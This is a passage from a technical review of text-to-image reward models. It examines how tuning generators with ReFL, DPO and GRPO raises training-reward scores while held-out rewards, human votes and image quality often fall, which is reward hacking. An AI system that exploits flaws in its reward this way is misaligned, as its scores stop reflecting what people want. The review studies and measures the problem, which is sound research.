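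Images with similar ImageReward scores can also get quite different human votes. The images that HPS chose from 64 candidates scored 0.6274, and people preferred them to the base model's images 67% of the time. Images from the generator tuned on ImageReward scored 0.6072, but people preferred them to the base model's 58% of the time. This is consistent with direct optimization inflating ImageReward scores, though the two cases also differ in method.

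On the benchmark prompts, the model tuned on PickScore scores 0.4908 on ImageReward, slightly above the 0.4822 of the model tuned on ImageReward itself, so the transfer ratio is 103%. People again preferred the ImageReward-tuned model, 58.67% to 55.09%. The difference in scores is tiny, since ImageReward has a standard deviation of about 1. Tuning on ImageReward raised the score by 0.50 on real prompts but by only 0.30 on the benchmark, about 41% less, while the gain from tuning on PickScore was 14% smaller on the benchmark. The ReFL training prompts came from DiffusionDB, so part of the gain from tuning on ImageReward was probably specific to prompts of that kind. Tuning directly on a reward therefore does not set an upper limit on the score that other models can reach, and a transfer ratio depends on the prompts as well as on the two rewards.

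Xu and colleagues built ImageReward, one of the reward models they compared. The real prompts came from the same source as ImageReward's training data, and they had developed their ReFL recipe with ImageReward. They don't say who ranked the images in this comparison. For the paper's ranking of six public generators and its main ReFL evaluation, the researchers ranked the images themselves, using the same rules as ImageReward's annotators. All of this favors ImageReward, which makes its near tie with PickScore more convincing and its narrow wins less so. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), from another team with its own reward models to promote, reports a different order. It found that optimizing ImageReward barely improved the images, while optimizing PickScore added detail but distorted style and color.

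### Votes that fall as tuning continues

ImageReward ranked the six untuned public generators in the same order as the researchers' own votes did on real users' prompts. But human preference fell when a generator was repeatedly optimized against ImageReward. For comparison with ReFL, Xu and colleagues ran RAFT, which generates 100,000 images, fine-tunes the generator on the 10,000 that ImageReward scores highest, and repeats. On real prompts, people preferred the result to the base model 49.86% of the time after one round, 30.85% after two and 20.97% after three. Xu and colleagues blame overfitting, but they don't give the ImageReward scores for each round, so readers can't compare them with the votes.

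*ROCM* (Shekhar and Zhang, 2025) plots the human preference predicted by the reward model alongside actual human preference. Shekhar and Zhang tuned a consistency model, a generator that needs only a few steps (eight here), by sending the reward's gradient back through all of them. They trained for 10,000 iterations at each setting of β, the strength of the KL penalty. At high β, predicted and actual preference nearly matched. As β decreased, predicted preference rose faster than actual preference, which peaked at β = 10⁻⁴ and then declined while the prediction kept rising.

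Shekhar and Zhang use six automatic scores elsewhere, but they don't report the held-out ones along this curve, so it's unclear whether any of those followed the decline. The nearest evidence is their comparison of models tuned with the KL penalty and with no penalty, on 500 prompts from Pick-a-Pic. For each model, they leave out the score it was trained on. The table omits BLIPScore, the BLIP counterpart of CLIPScore. The paper prints the tuned models' HPS v2 scores at ten times the base model's scale, so the table divides them by ten.

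| Training reward | Penalty | PickScore | HPS v2 | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 21.181 | 0.261 | 6.005 | 0.254 | 0.023 |
| HPS v2 | None | 21.288 | | 6.538 | 0.247 | 0.298 |
| HPS v2 | KL | 21.690 | | 6.394 | 0.263 | 0.651 |
| PickScore | None | | 0.273 | 5.957 | 0.254 | 0.163 |
| PickScore | KL | | 0.279 | 6.301 | 0.268 | 0.485 |
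| CLIPScore | None | 21.010 | 0.248 | 6.115 | | 0.039 |
| CLIPScore | KL | 21.420 | 0.279 | 6.226 | | 0.334 |
| Aesthetic score | None | 21.237 | 0.264 | | 0.260 | 0.186 |
| Aesthetic score | KL | 21.626 | 0.286 | | 0.266 | 0.521 |

Removing the penalty lowers 19 of the 20 held-out scores, counting BLIPScore. The exception is the aesthetic score after tuning on HPS v2, which rises from 6.394 to 6.538, another sign that those two scores are closely related. Comparing the two tuned models on held-out scores therefore reveals the harm. But 15 of the 20 scores without the penalty are still higher than the base model's, so a researcher who compared only the unpenalized model with the base would usually have reported success.

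Shared backbones don't explain which scores held up. Without the penalty, the model tuned on PickScore kept about two-thirds of the penalized model's HPS v2 gain but only 30% of its ImageReward gain, as a shared backbone would predict. The model tuned on HPS v2 showed the reverse, keeping 21% of the PickScore gain and 44% of the ImageReward gain. Three older tuning methods that Shekhar and Zhang applied to an ordinary diffusion model show the same reversal. When trained on HPS v2, all three lowered PickScore from 21.590 to between 21.179 and 21.451 and raised ImageReward from 0.331 to at least 0.504, though there are no human votes on those images.

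A generator's reward score can also rise without any tuning. *Guidance Matters* (2026) finds that HPS v2 scores tend to rise when the user increases the guidance scale, the setting that controls how strongly the generator follows the prompt, and that the newer HPSv3 has the same weakness.

In Shekhar and Zhang's main user study, ten participants judged 300 pairs of images, each comparing their best model for a given reward with RLCM, an earlier method that tunes consistency models with PPO. Participants preferred the new method's images overall and for visual appeal, whichever reward it had used. The gains in prompt alignment were smaller, and there was almost none after tuning on the aesthetic score. The held-out scores show a similar pattern. For models tuned on the aesthetic score, the penalized versions score 0.2 to 0.35 higher than RLCM on PickScore, while CLIPScore differs by at most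 0.002. Because both images in each pair came from tuned generators, the study can't show whether a held-out gain over the base model was real.

*Z-Reward* (2026) reports that its reward scores rose steadily during tuning and that people in a blind evaluation on the same held-out prompts also preferred the optimized model. The prompts were new to the generator, but the scores came from the reward it was trained on, so the human votes are the only independent evidence of improvement.

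### Reward models against labels on single images

The votes so far compare whole generators, so they are little help in finding where a reward model goes wrong. *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduces the TIA2 benchmark for this purpose. It has 550 prompts with 50 Stable Diffusion 2.1 images each, 27,500 in all. Three annotators labeled each image good or bad, mainly for whether it matched the prompt, and the majority decided. About 42% of the images were labeled good.

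The measure is AUROC, the probability that a reward model scores a randomly chosen good image above a randomly chosen bad one for the same prompt. Guessing gives 0.5. The general prompts come from several public collections, the counting prompts ask for one to six of an object, and the composition prompts ask for two different objects.

| Reward model | General (100 prompts) | Counting (150) | Composition (300) |
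|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

Training on votes helped, since ImageReward and PickScore beat plain CLIP and BLIP-2 (a successor to BLIP) on all three sets. They still ranked a bad image above a good one in more than a fifth of cases, and they fail on some of the same prompts. For six chairs, PickScore's AUROC is 0.18 and ImageReward's is 0.30, so both usually score wrong images above correct ones, while CLIP reaches 0.80 and BLIP-2 reaches 0.67. For six airplanes, PickScore, ImageReward and BLIP-2 are all below 0.35 and CLIP is at 0.91. These figures are noisy, with only 50 images per prompt, but at least for chairs the error seems to come from the votes rather than the encoder.

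Other errors do vary with the encoder. For "an apple and a deer", Kim and colleagues show a good and a bad image. BLIP-2 and ImageReward score the bad one higher, while CLIP and PickScore score the good one higher. For "a book and a teddy bear", all four score the bad one higher. Kim and colleagues picked these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs don't show how common either pattern is.

TextNorm, the method Kim and colleagues propose, asks whether an image fits its prompt x₀ better than it fits similar prompts with a different meaning:

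adjusted reward = exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) / [exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(r(xⱼ, y)/τ)]

Here y is the image, r is the original reward and τ is a constant that sets how sharp the comparison is. The xⱼ are the contrasting prompts, which GPT-4 writes when simple rules are not enough. For "a photo of two dogs", they might include "a photo of three dogs". ImageReward gives one image made for "a deer and an orange" a score of 0.377 for that prompt and 1.097 for "a deer" alone. This strongly suggests that the orange is missing, so the adjustment lowers the image's score. PickScore gives the same image a slightly higher score for the full prompt (0.228) than for "a deer" (0.220), so its scores don't reveal the problem.

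Such cases led Kim and colleagues to combine the adjusted ImageReward and PickScore. On the whole benchmark, PickScore alone has an AUROC of 0.764. The adjustment raises it to 0.780, and the ensemble raises it further to 0.822. The ensemble gives the larger gain. Its two models have different backbones and were trained on votes from different people, so a good part of their error must not be shared. These figures are probably a little high, because Kim and colleagues tuned TextNorm's settings on the benchmark itself.

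They then optimized Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each reward and looked at the results. When they picked the best of 16, 64 and 256 images, BLIP-2's choices got worse as the pool grew. They stopped fine-tuning at the point where the most images scored above the base model's on the training reward, so a poor reward could both misdirect training and end it at the wrong point.

Three annotators compared the fine-tuned generators on 60 sets of images. With supervised fine-tuning on the images each reward scored highest, the generator tuned on TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on prompt alignment as those tuned on ImageReward or PickScore, with about the same image quality. With reinforcement learning, its lead on alignment was larger, but its image quality suffered. Kim and colleagues suspect that this happened because the benchmark's annotators had judged mainly alignment, and reinforcement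 learning, as the stronger optimizer, improved alignment at the expense of quality.

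## Pick-a-Pic as training data for both generator and judge

ReFL, DRaFT and reinforcement learning all train the generator to raise a reward model's score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on preference pairs and needs no reward model, but researchers still use reward models to evaluate the result. Much DPO work trains on votes from Pick-a-Pic, and PickScore was trained on them too. PickScore is therefore not fully held out, even though it took no part in the DPO training.

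### Learning from votes without a reward model

DPO, first developed for language models, treats the generator as its own reward model. An image's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the tuned generator to its probability under the original. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two images' implicit rewards into a predicted vote, and training adjusts the generator to bring these predictions closer to the real votes.

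The probability of a finished image is very hard to compute for a diffusion model. Diffusion-DPO, developed by Bram Wallace and colleagues, uses errors in noise prediction instead. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, give the derivation. Each training step adds random noise ε to both images of a pair and compares how well the two generators predict it:

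r(x) = ‖ε − ε_original‖² − ‖ε − ε_tuned‖²

loss = −log σ(β [r(winner) − r(loser)])

Here β also absorbs some constants. The implicit reward r is positive when the tuned generator predicts the noise in an image better than the original does. Suppose β is 5,000, and the tuned generator's squared error is 0.0001 lower than the original's on the winner and 0.0001 higher on the loser. The difference in r between the two images is 0.0002, and multiplying it by β gives 1. The predicted chance that a person picks the winner is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. Before training, the two generators are identical, so the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

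### What PickScore and the tuned generators have in common

Diffusion-DPO and several successors train on version 2 of Pick-a-Pic. Like Diffusion-DPO, *ToPO* (2026) removes ties, about 12% of the comparisons, which leaves 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts. It reports PickScore, HPS v2, ImageReward, CLIP and aesthetic scores, as does *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025). *FestDPO* (2026), which applies DPO to few-step generators, reports PickScore and the aesthetic score throughout its experiments.

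PickScore learned from 583,747 examples in version 1 of Pick-a-Pic. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports 959,040 pairs in the version 2 training set. If version 2 includes everything in version 1, about 61% of the votes available to a generator trained on version 2 also trained PickScore. If it doesn't, the generator and PickScore still learned from votes cast through the same website. For methods trained on version 1, such as the one in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), the generator and PickScore learned from the same release.

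The test prompts are better separated from the training data. Kang et al. and Wu et al. both train on one split of Pick-a-Pic and test on prompts from another. They also test on prompts from HPD v2, and Kang et al. add Parti-Prompts. Wu et al. say the 500 Pick-a-Pic test prompts came from users of the website, but they don't say whether those users also voted on training pairs. New prompts prevent a generator from gaining by memorizing particular pictures, but they don't remove the influence of the voters' shared tastes.

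Researchers have also used the test split to make choices during development. Wu and colleagues chose the saved checkpoint of one baseline by its PickScore on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts. Kang and colleagues compared three values of a training setting by the average of five rewards, including PickScore, on the same prompts. The PickScores reported for these models on that split are slightly optimistic, because both groups used PickScore in choosing them.

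### Diffusion-DPO's win rates over the untuned generator

Kang and colleagues measure success by win rate, which is how often the tuned generator's image scores higher than the untuned generator's image for the same prompt and random seed. The table gives win rates for the officially released Diffusion-DPO models.

| Generator and test prompts | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward | CLIP | Aesthetic score |
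|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | 72.6% | 73.3% | 68.1% | 60.7% | 50.9% |
| SDXL, Parti-Prompts | 63.2% | 68.6% | 68.1% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| SDXL, HPD v2 | 68.3% | 72.3% | 67.9% | 54.9% | 54.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | 77.8% | 69.3% | 64.6% | 56.9% | 67.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Parti-Prompts | 69.6% | 66.9% | 60.8% | 56.6% | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPD v2 | 79.9% | 70.8% | 62.8% | 57.0% | 69.3% |

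If training on the same votes as the generator inflated PickScore's win rates, they should exceed those of HPS v2 and ImageReward, which are not known to have learned from Pick-a-Pic votes. On SDXL, however, HPS v2 gives a higher win rate than PickScore on all three sets of prompts. The same is true for the three other tuning methods that Kang and colleagues tried on SDXL. ImageReward gives a higher win rate than PickScore in eight of these twelve comparisons.

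On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore leads HPS v2 by 8.5 points on Pick-a-Pic prompts and 9.1 on HPD v2 prompts, so the prompts can't explain the lead. The shared votes can't explain it alone either, because the order reverses for other methods that use the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on only the winning images, has a win rate on Pick-a-Pic prompts of 84.2% under HPS v2 and 80.0% under PickScore. The order also reverses for two other preference methods, Diffusion-KTO and DSPO.

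The difference may come from what each method can learn. Most of Pick-a-Pic's images come from generators newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so training an old generator to copy the winners improves it in every respect, even those in which winners and losers are alike. DPO learns from the differences between winners and losers, so it depends more on the voters' particular tastes, which PickScore also learned.

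Win rates also count a tiny lead as a full win, so a win rate of 72.6% doesn't mean that PickScore predicts 72.6% of people would prefer the tuned image. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), whose method also trains on Pick-a-Pic, nonetheless calls win rates much more robust than absolute reward values. Kang and colleagues' average PickScore for SDXL on Pick-a-Pic prompts rises from 22.27 to 22.72, a gap of 0.45, which implies that only about 61% of people would choose the tuned image.

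Kang and colleagues also tested whether the tuned generators had learned to predict votes. They took 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic's validation split and counted how often the implicit reward was higher for the winner. The released Diffusion-DPO model scored 48.3% and DSPO scored 51.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Kang and colleagues' own method, which lets the reference generator change during training, scored 60.1%. The implicit reward is a noisy measure, but these results make it doubtful that the older methods raised PickScore by learning the detailed preferences of Pick-a-Pic's voters. The new method learned more from the votes, and it raised the other rewards as well as PickScore. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its win rates were higher than Diffusion-DPO's by 9.6 points on PickScore, 11.8 on HPS v2 and 8.6 on ImageReward.

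Even a large PickScore lead would be ambiguous. The generator might have learned quirks of Pick-a-Pic's voters that people in general don't have, and the lead would then reflect an error it shares with PickScore. But these voters were users judging pictures for prompts they had written, and PickScore may capture what such users want better than a reward trained on hired annotators' votes. PickScore might also vary less between random seeds than the other rewards, so the same improvement would produce a higher win rate. The lack of a lead on SDXL doesn't rule out shared error, because HPS v2 started from the same weights as PickScore.

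A cleaner test would split Pick-a-Pic's users into two groups, tune the generator on the first group's votes, and train a separate copy of PickScore on each group's votes. If the tuned generator's score rose less on the second group's copy than on the first's, the difference would measure the effect of training the generator and judge on the same votes.

### Human votes on a generator trained on Pick-a-Pic images

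Kang and colleagues report no human votes, but Wu and colleagues do. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic images with a method that needs only good examples. They chose the 500 images that HPS v2 scored highest instead of using the dataset's human votes. They excluded HPS v2 from the evaluation, reasoning that the score used to pick the training images could leak into the result.

That precaution removes little of HPS v2's influence. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with PickScore choosing the 500 images, so both transfer ratios can be calculated. On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, the average PickScore rose by 0.84 when HPS v2 chose the images and by 1.08 when PickScore did, a ratio of 78%. The average HPS v2 score rose 93% as much when PickScore chose the images as when HPS v2 did. These ratios are far above the one-fifth that Clark and colleagues found with DRaFT, probably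 because the generator here learns from existing pictures and can't follow a reward's gradient toward images that only that reward overrates. Supervised fine-tuning alone on the images HPS v2 chose gave 67% of the PickScore gain and 76% of the HPS v2 gain.

In the user study, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared images for 60 HPD v2 prompts, and the majority of 35 votes decided each prompt. The tuned generator won 75% of prompts against the untuned one. On the full set of HPD v2 prompts, its automatic win rates were 90.5% by PickScore, 87.7% by ImageReward, 82.9% by the aesthetic predictor and 46.6% by CLIP. ImageReward has a different backbone from PickScore and learned from different votes, but its figure is almost as far above the human result, so the overstatement can't come mainly from the Pick-a-Pic votes.

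The human figure is uncertain by about six percentage points because there were only 60 prompts. Majority voting tends to widen a lead, so the share of individual votes for the tuned generator was probably below 75%. PickScore also influenced the human test, because Wu and colleagues generated five images per prompt and showed people the one with the median PickScore.

The automatic scores came closer to the human votes when both generators were tuned. Against a Diffusion-DPO model that had first been fine-tuned on the same 500 images, Wu and colleagues' generator won the human vote on 56.7% of prompts, and its average automatic win rate was 59.6%. Against a similar Diffusion-KTO model, the figures were 66.7% and 63.8%. Wu and colleagues cite this agreement as support for the automatic scores. Against the untuned generator, the automatic average of 76.9% is also close to the human result,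 but only because CLIP's low figure offsets the three high ones.

### Training on one reward's choices and testing with the others

*Follow-Your-Preference* replaces the human voters with reward models, so it can vary the source of the labels while keeping everything else fixed. For each prompt and partly masked picture, the researchers generated 16 candidate fillings. One reward model, the labeller, scored them, and the fillings with the highest and lowest scores became a preference pair for DPO. The researchers repeated this for nine labellers and two inpainting generators, then scored every tuned generator with all nine reward models and GPT-4.

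GPT-4 graded images out of 100 for looks, structure and fit to the prompt. The table shows the change from the untuned generator on BrushBench, one of two sets of test images, for the labellers most often used as image rewards. Each column has its own scale, so values can only be compared within a column.

| Generator | Labeller | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS v2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
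| BrushNet | Random pairs | −0.001 | −0.032 | −0.003 | −0.008 | −0.21 |
| BrushNet | Aesthetic predictor | +0.052 | +0.277 | +0.088 | +0.085 | +2.21 |
| BrushNet | ImageReward | +0.037 | +0.174 | +0.020 | +0.163 | +0.95 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | +0.029 | +0.176 | +0.121 | −0.187 | +3.34 |
| BrushNet | HPS v2 | +0.051 | +0.173 | +0.004 | +0.309 | +0.52 |
| BrushNet | All nine combined | +0.060 | +0.320 | +0.096 | +0.288 | +2.78 |
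| FLUX.1 Fill | Random pairs | +0.002 | +0.012 | +0.001 | −0.001 | −0.42 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Aesthetic predictor | +0.003 | +0.063 | +0.010 | +0.044 | +0.02 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | ImageReward | +0.005 | +0.063 | +0.009 | +0.042 | +0.24 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | +0.007 | +0.119 | +0.014 | +0.054 | +0.25 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPS v2 | +0.012 | +0.144 | +0.029 | +0.129 | +0.76 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | All nine combined | +0.013 | +0.124 | +0.019 | +0.084 | +0.69 |

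Some reward models give higher scores to generators trained on their own labels. Two generators were each tested on two sets of images. Excluding the versions trained with the combined labeller, HPS v2 gave its highest score to the version trained on its own labels in all four cases. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor did the same only in the two BrushNet cases, and ImageReward never did.

PickScore and HPS v2 start from the same weights, but the transfer ratio between them also depends on the generator. On BrushNet, pairs labelled by HPS v2 raised PickScore by only 0.004, which is 3% of the gain from pairs labelled by PickScore, and pairs labelled by PickScore lowered HPS v2. On FLUX.1 Fill, pairs labelled by HPS v2 raised PickScore about twice as much as pairs labelled by PickScore did.

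The researchers attribute this to the reward models' different tastes. Generators trained on HPS v2's choices make brighter, busier and more colorful images than those trained on PickScore's. This is too much for BrushNet, whose images are already vivid, but it improves FLUX.1 Fill's plain ones. The 2026 extension of *Follow-Your-Preference* looked for the source of this difference in the human votes. GPT-4 rated 1,000 preference pairs from each training set for brightness, composition and color. Winners outscored losers by 1.4, 3.6 and 4.1 points in HPD v2, and by 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2 in Pick-a-Pic.

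These figures explain HPS v2's color preference better than PickScore's. If the votes don't depend on color, a reward trained on them shouldn't either, but the researchers describe PickScore as preferring muted images. Their comparison of tuned generators doesn't include an untuned one, so PickScore may seem muted partly by contrast with HPS v2.

*Follow-Your-Preference* also reports that the aesthetic score, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 all rose as the researchers added candidates and training data labelled by HPS v2. GPT-4's grade, however, dropped markedly in the later stages, which suggests that the images got worse. If these reward models share a bias, as the researchers suspect, it would then extend to ImageReward, despite its BLIP backbone. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge too, agreeing with volunteers on 86% of 500 randomly chosen pairs, compared with 82% for HPS v2, 80% for PickScore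 and the aesthetic predictor, and 77% for ImageReward.

The combined labeller ranks the 16 candidates separately under each of the nine reward models and averages the ranks, so a model doesn't get more influence by having a wider score range. By GPT-4's grades, it was second-best in three of the four cases and never best. Its advantage is that it did well on both generators, while no single labeller was best on both. The FLUX.1 Fill differences on BrushBench are small relative to the standard deviation of GPT-4's grades for the untuned model, which was about 0.41.

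Averaging did not remove all the reward hacking. The 2026 extension compared the original ensemble with two versions that calibrate the reward models differently. With FLUX.1 Fill, the original scored higher than both alternatives on HPS v2, but its GPT-4 grade was lower, at 87.6 compared with 88.5 for each of them. One alternative amplified biases the reward models shared, which the researchers offset by giving more weight to CLIPScore and Perception Encoder, a newer image-text model. They also tried weighting each reward model by the GPT-4 grade of the generator it had labelled. This raised the FLUX.1 Fill grade to 89.2, but GPT-4's grades then determined both the weights and the result. Volunteers in the user study compared only the ensemble-tuned generators with other systems, so there are no human votes on which single labeller produced the best images.

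## Reinforcement learning runs scored on unseen rewards

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of image pairs. Reinforcement learning scores new images after every update to the generator, so it can lead the generator to exploit a reward's mistakes on images very different from those it made before tuning. Researchers often check such runs with held-out rewards, which some papers call unseen rewards. How informative this check is depends partly on the training reward. Some runs optimize a rule-based reward, such as whether the requested text is legible, and hold out preference models such as PickScore. Others optimize one preference model and hold out the rest.

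### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Many recent runs use group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images, between 8 and 24 in the studies below, and the training reward scores each one. GRPO then computes every image's advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO makes the denoising steps that led to above-average images more probable and those that led to below-average images less probable. Like PPO, it clips each update, and it can add a KL penalty for drifting from a reference generator. GRPO needs some randomness in the steps, but recent generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the image. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method that several of these studies build on, therefore adds fresh noise at each step.

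Dividing by the standard deviation removes the reward's scale. If four images score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 on HPS v2, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four images that score 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 get the same advantages, although the differences between them are a hundred times larger. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the first case an illusory advantage. When a reward barely separates the images in a group, GRPO magnifies differences that may be only errors in the reward.

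### Training on legible text and correct objects

*GARDO* tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on one of two rule-based rewards. The first uses optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the text in an image:

reward = max(1 − Nₑ / N_ref, 0)

Here N_ref is the number of characters in the requested text, and Nₑ is the number of single-character changes needed to correct what the software read. If the prompt asks for a sign with "GARDO" and the software reads "GARD", Nₑ is 1 and N_ref is 5, so the reward is 0.8. The other training reward is the GenEval score.

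The unseen rewards are the aesthetic predictor, PickScore, ImageReward, CLIPScore and HPSv3 (a newer preference model built on a vision-language model). They score four images for each of the 200 DrawBench prompts, while the GenEval and OCR columns use those tasks' own test prompts. The diversity column measures how much the images for one prompt differ. The rows with a KL penalty also omit division by the standard deviation.

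| Training reward | Method | OCR | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score | HPSv3 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model | 0.58 | 0.63 | 22.40 | 5.07 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 28.2 | 21.84 |
| OCR | Plain GRPO, 600 steps | 0.93 | 0.52 | 21.82 | 4.67 | 8.11 | 0.61 | 27.9 | 18.15 |
| OCR | GRPO with KL penalty, 600 steps | 0.86 | 0.64 | 22.45 | 5.08 | 9.89 | 0.90 | 28.6 | 21.32 |
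| OCR | GARDO, 600 steps | 0.92 | 0.65 | 22.41 | 5.07 | 9.75 | 0.92 | 28.7 | 21.60 |
| OCR | GARDO, 1,400 steps | 0.96 | 0.60 | 22.31 | 5.02 | 9.51 | 0.87 | 28.7 | 21.03 |
| GenEval | Plain GRPO, 2,000 steps | 0.60 | 0.95 | 21.92 | 4.80 | 6.73 | 0.73 | 28.4 | 15.6 |
| GenEval | GRPO with KL penalty, 2,000 steps | 0.64 | 0.81 | 22.5 | 5.15 | 10.17 | 0.97 | 28.7 | 21.73 |
| GenEval | GARDO, 2,000 steps | 0.68 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 5.09 | 9.27 | 0.95 | 29.4 | 24.95 |

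Plain GRPO on the OCR reward raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.93, but all five unseen rewards fell. The 0.58 drop in PickScore implies that only 36% of people would prefer the tuned images. When GenEval was the training reward, four of the five fell and CLIPScore rose slightly, from 28.2 to 28.4. CLIPScore is the unseen reward most similar to GenEval, because it measures how well an image matches its prompt and GenEval rewards images that contain what the prompt names.

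*GARDO* describes the images from plain GRPO as noisy, with blurred backgrounds and visual artifacts. It reports no human votes, so the evidence of damage comes from sample images. The damage was to qualities the rules ignore, which preference models were trained to judge. Plain GRPO did improve what the rules measure. In a separate test, training with it on prompts for one to nine objects raised accuracy on prompts for ten objects from 0.01 to 0.28.

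Removing the division by the standard deviation made the unseen rewards fall slightly less. In the OCR run, PickScore fell to 22.05 instead of 21.82, and HPSv3 to 8.32 instead of 8.11.

The KL penalty did more. It brought all five unseen rewards above the base model's scores in both tasks, but it slowed learning, and GenEval reached only 0.81. GARDO's remedy is to apply the penalty only to images whose training reward looks suspicious. It compares how often an image beats the rest of its batch on the training reward with how often it wins on the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward:

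uncertainty = win rate on the training reward − average win rate on the other two

An image that beats 90% of the batch on OCR, 20% on the aesthetic predictor and 30% on ImageReward has an uncertainty of 0.65. At the start of training, the penalty applies to the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. GARDO also resets the reference generator as training proceeds and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the others in their group.

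GARDO's gate uses the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, so neither is held out, although the paper lists both as unseen. In the GenEval run, both scores ended above the base model's. PickScore (22.34 against 22.40) and HPSv3 (9.27 against 9.70), which the gate doesn't use, ended below the base model's. CLIPScore, also outside the gate, rose to 29.4. GARDO still beat plain GRPO on all five scores, but the claim that it matched the base model's quality is weaker on the held-out ones.

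Preference scores can also rise while the images become more alike. *GARDO* repeats the GenEval experiment with DiffusionNFT, another reinforcement learning algorithm. With a KL penalty, 400 steps of training raised PickScore from 22.40 to 22.54, ImageReward from 0.83 to 1.14 and HPSv3 from 9.70 to 11.51, while diversity fell from 21.84 to 13.87. With GARDO's changes, all five unseen rewards rose, but diversity was still only 14.57.

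### When the damage is milder

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, also trained on OCR scores, but with preference pairs instead of reinforcement learning. They generated 64 images for each of 1,000 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and used the scores to choose one winner and one loser per prompt. They then tuned the generator with FlowDPO, which adapts DPO to generators of this type.

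Han and colleagues attribute the damage to what they call manifold drift. FlowDPO lowers the generator's error on winners and raises its error on losers. Raising the error on losers pushes the generator away from them without specifying where it should go, so the finished images can leave the set of images that the original generator could make.

They demonstrate it with a toy generator that produces points on a curved surface in three dimensions. The preferred points lie on two bumps, which they identify by horizontal position. After FlowDPO in one setting, 92% of the generated points had a preferred horizontal position, but none of them lay on the surface. Training on the winners alone put 93.6% in the preferred region and kept 88.3% of all points on the surface. FlowDPO would still have scored well on a second reward that measured only horizontal position.

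Han and colleagues held out GenEval, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward for the real generator. UnifiedReward is another preference model built on a language model that takes images as input. The table gives scores at a guidance scale of 4.5 and the researchers' description of sample images. Their own method, ThermoDPO, adds a term that ties the generator to the winning images.

| Tuning | OCR | GenEval | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward | Sample images |
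|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 | |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 | Noticeably worse |
| FlowDPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 | Noticeably worse |
| FlowDPO plus training on winners | 0.88 | 0.64 | 8.85 | 3.10 | Noticeably worse |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 | Close to the original |
| Training on winners only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 | Close to the original |

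The held-out scores fell clearly for plain FlowDPO. With a KL penalty, GenEval and HPSv3 fell very slightly and UnifiedReward rose. Adding training on winners to FlowDPO raised all three held-out scores slightly above the base model's, although Han and colleagues found the images visibly worse. Comparing scores only with the base model's would have missed that damage, but comparing the tuned generators with each other would have revealed it, since the three that damaged the images score below the other two on every held-out measure. Shekhar and Zhang's runs with and without a KL penalty showed the same pattern.

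The guidance scale can reverse the result. At a scale of 2.0, the untuned generator scores 5.38 on HPSv3 and 2.78 on UnifiedReward, and plain FlowDPO raises these to 7.18 and 2.97. Han and colleagues' percentages don't show this because they report every change relative to the untuned generator at a scale of 4.5. With a second generator, FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, FlowDPO also raised all three held-out scores at the lowest guidance setting but lowered them when guidance was turned up. The untuned generators may perform so poorly at low guidance that the improvement from tuning hides the damage it does.

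Han and colleagues rank the methods by their average percentage gain over four scores, including OCR, the training reward. ThermoDPO leads with 16.0%. Without OCR, training on winners only has the largest average gain, 9.0% against 5.5% for ThermoDPO. Percentage gains in raw reward scores mean little, though, because the scores have no natural zero.

They also ran a human comparison on the first 30 test prompts. A single annotator, one of the paper's authors, judged text accuracy and visual quality separately and could declare a tie. ThermoDPO did better than the alternatives on visual quality and about as well on text accuracy. Because the comparison used only 30 prompts and an author was the judge, it adds little to the description of the samples.

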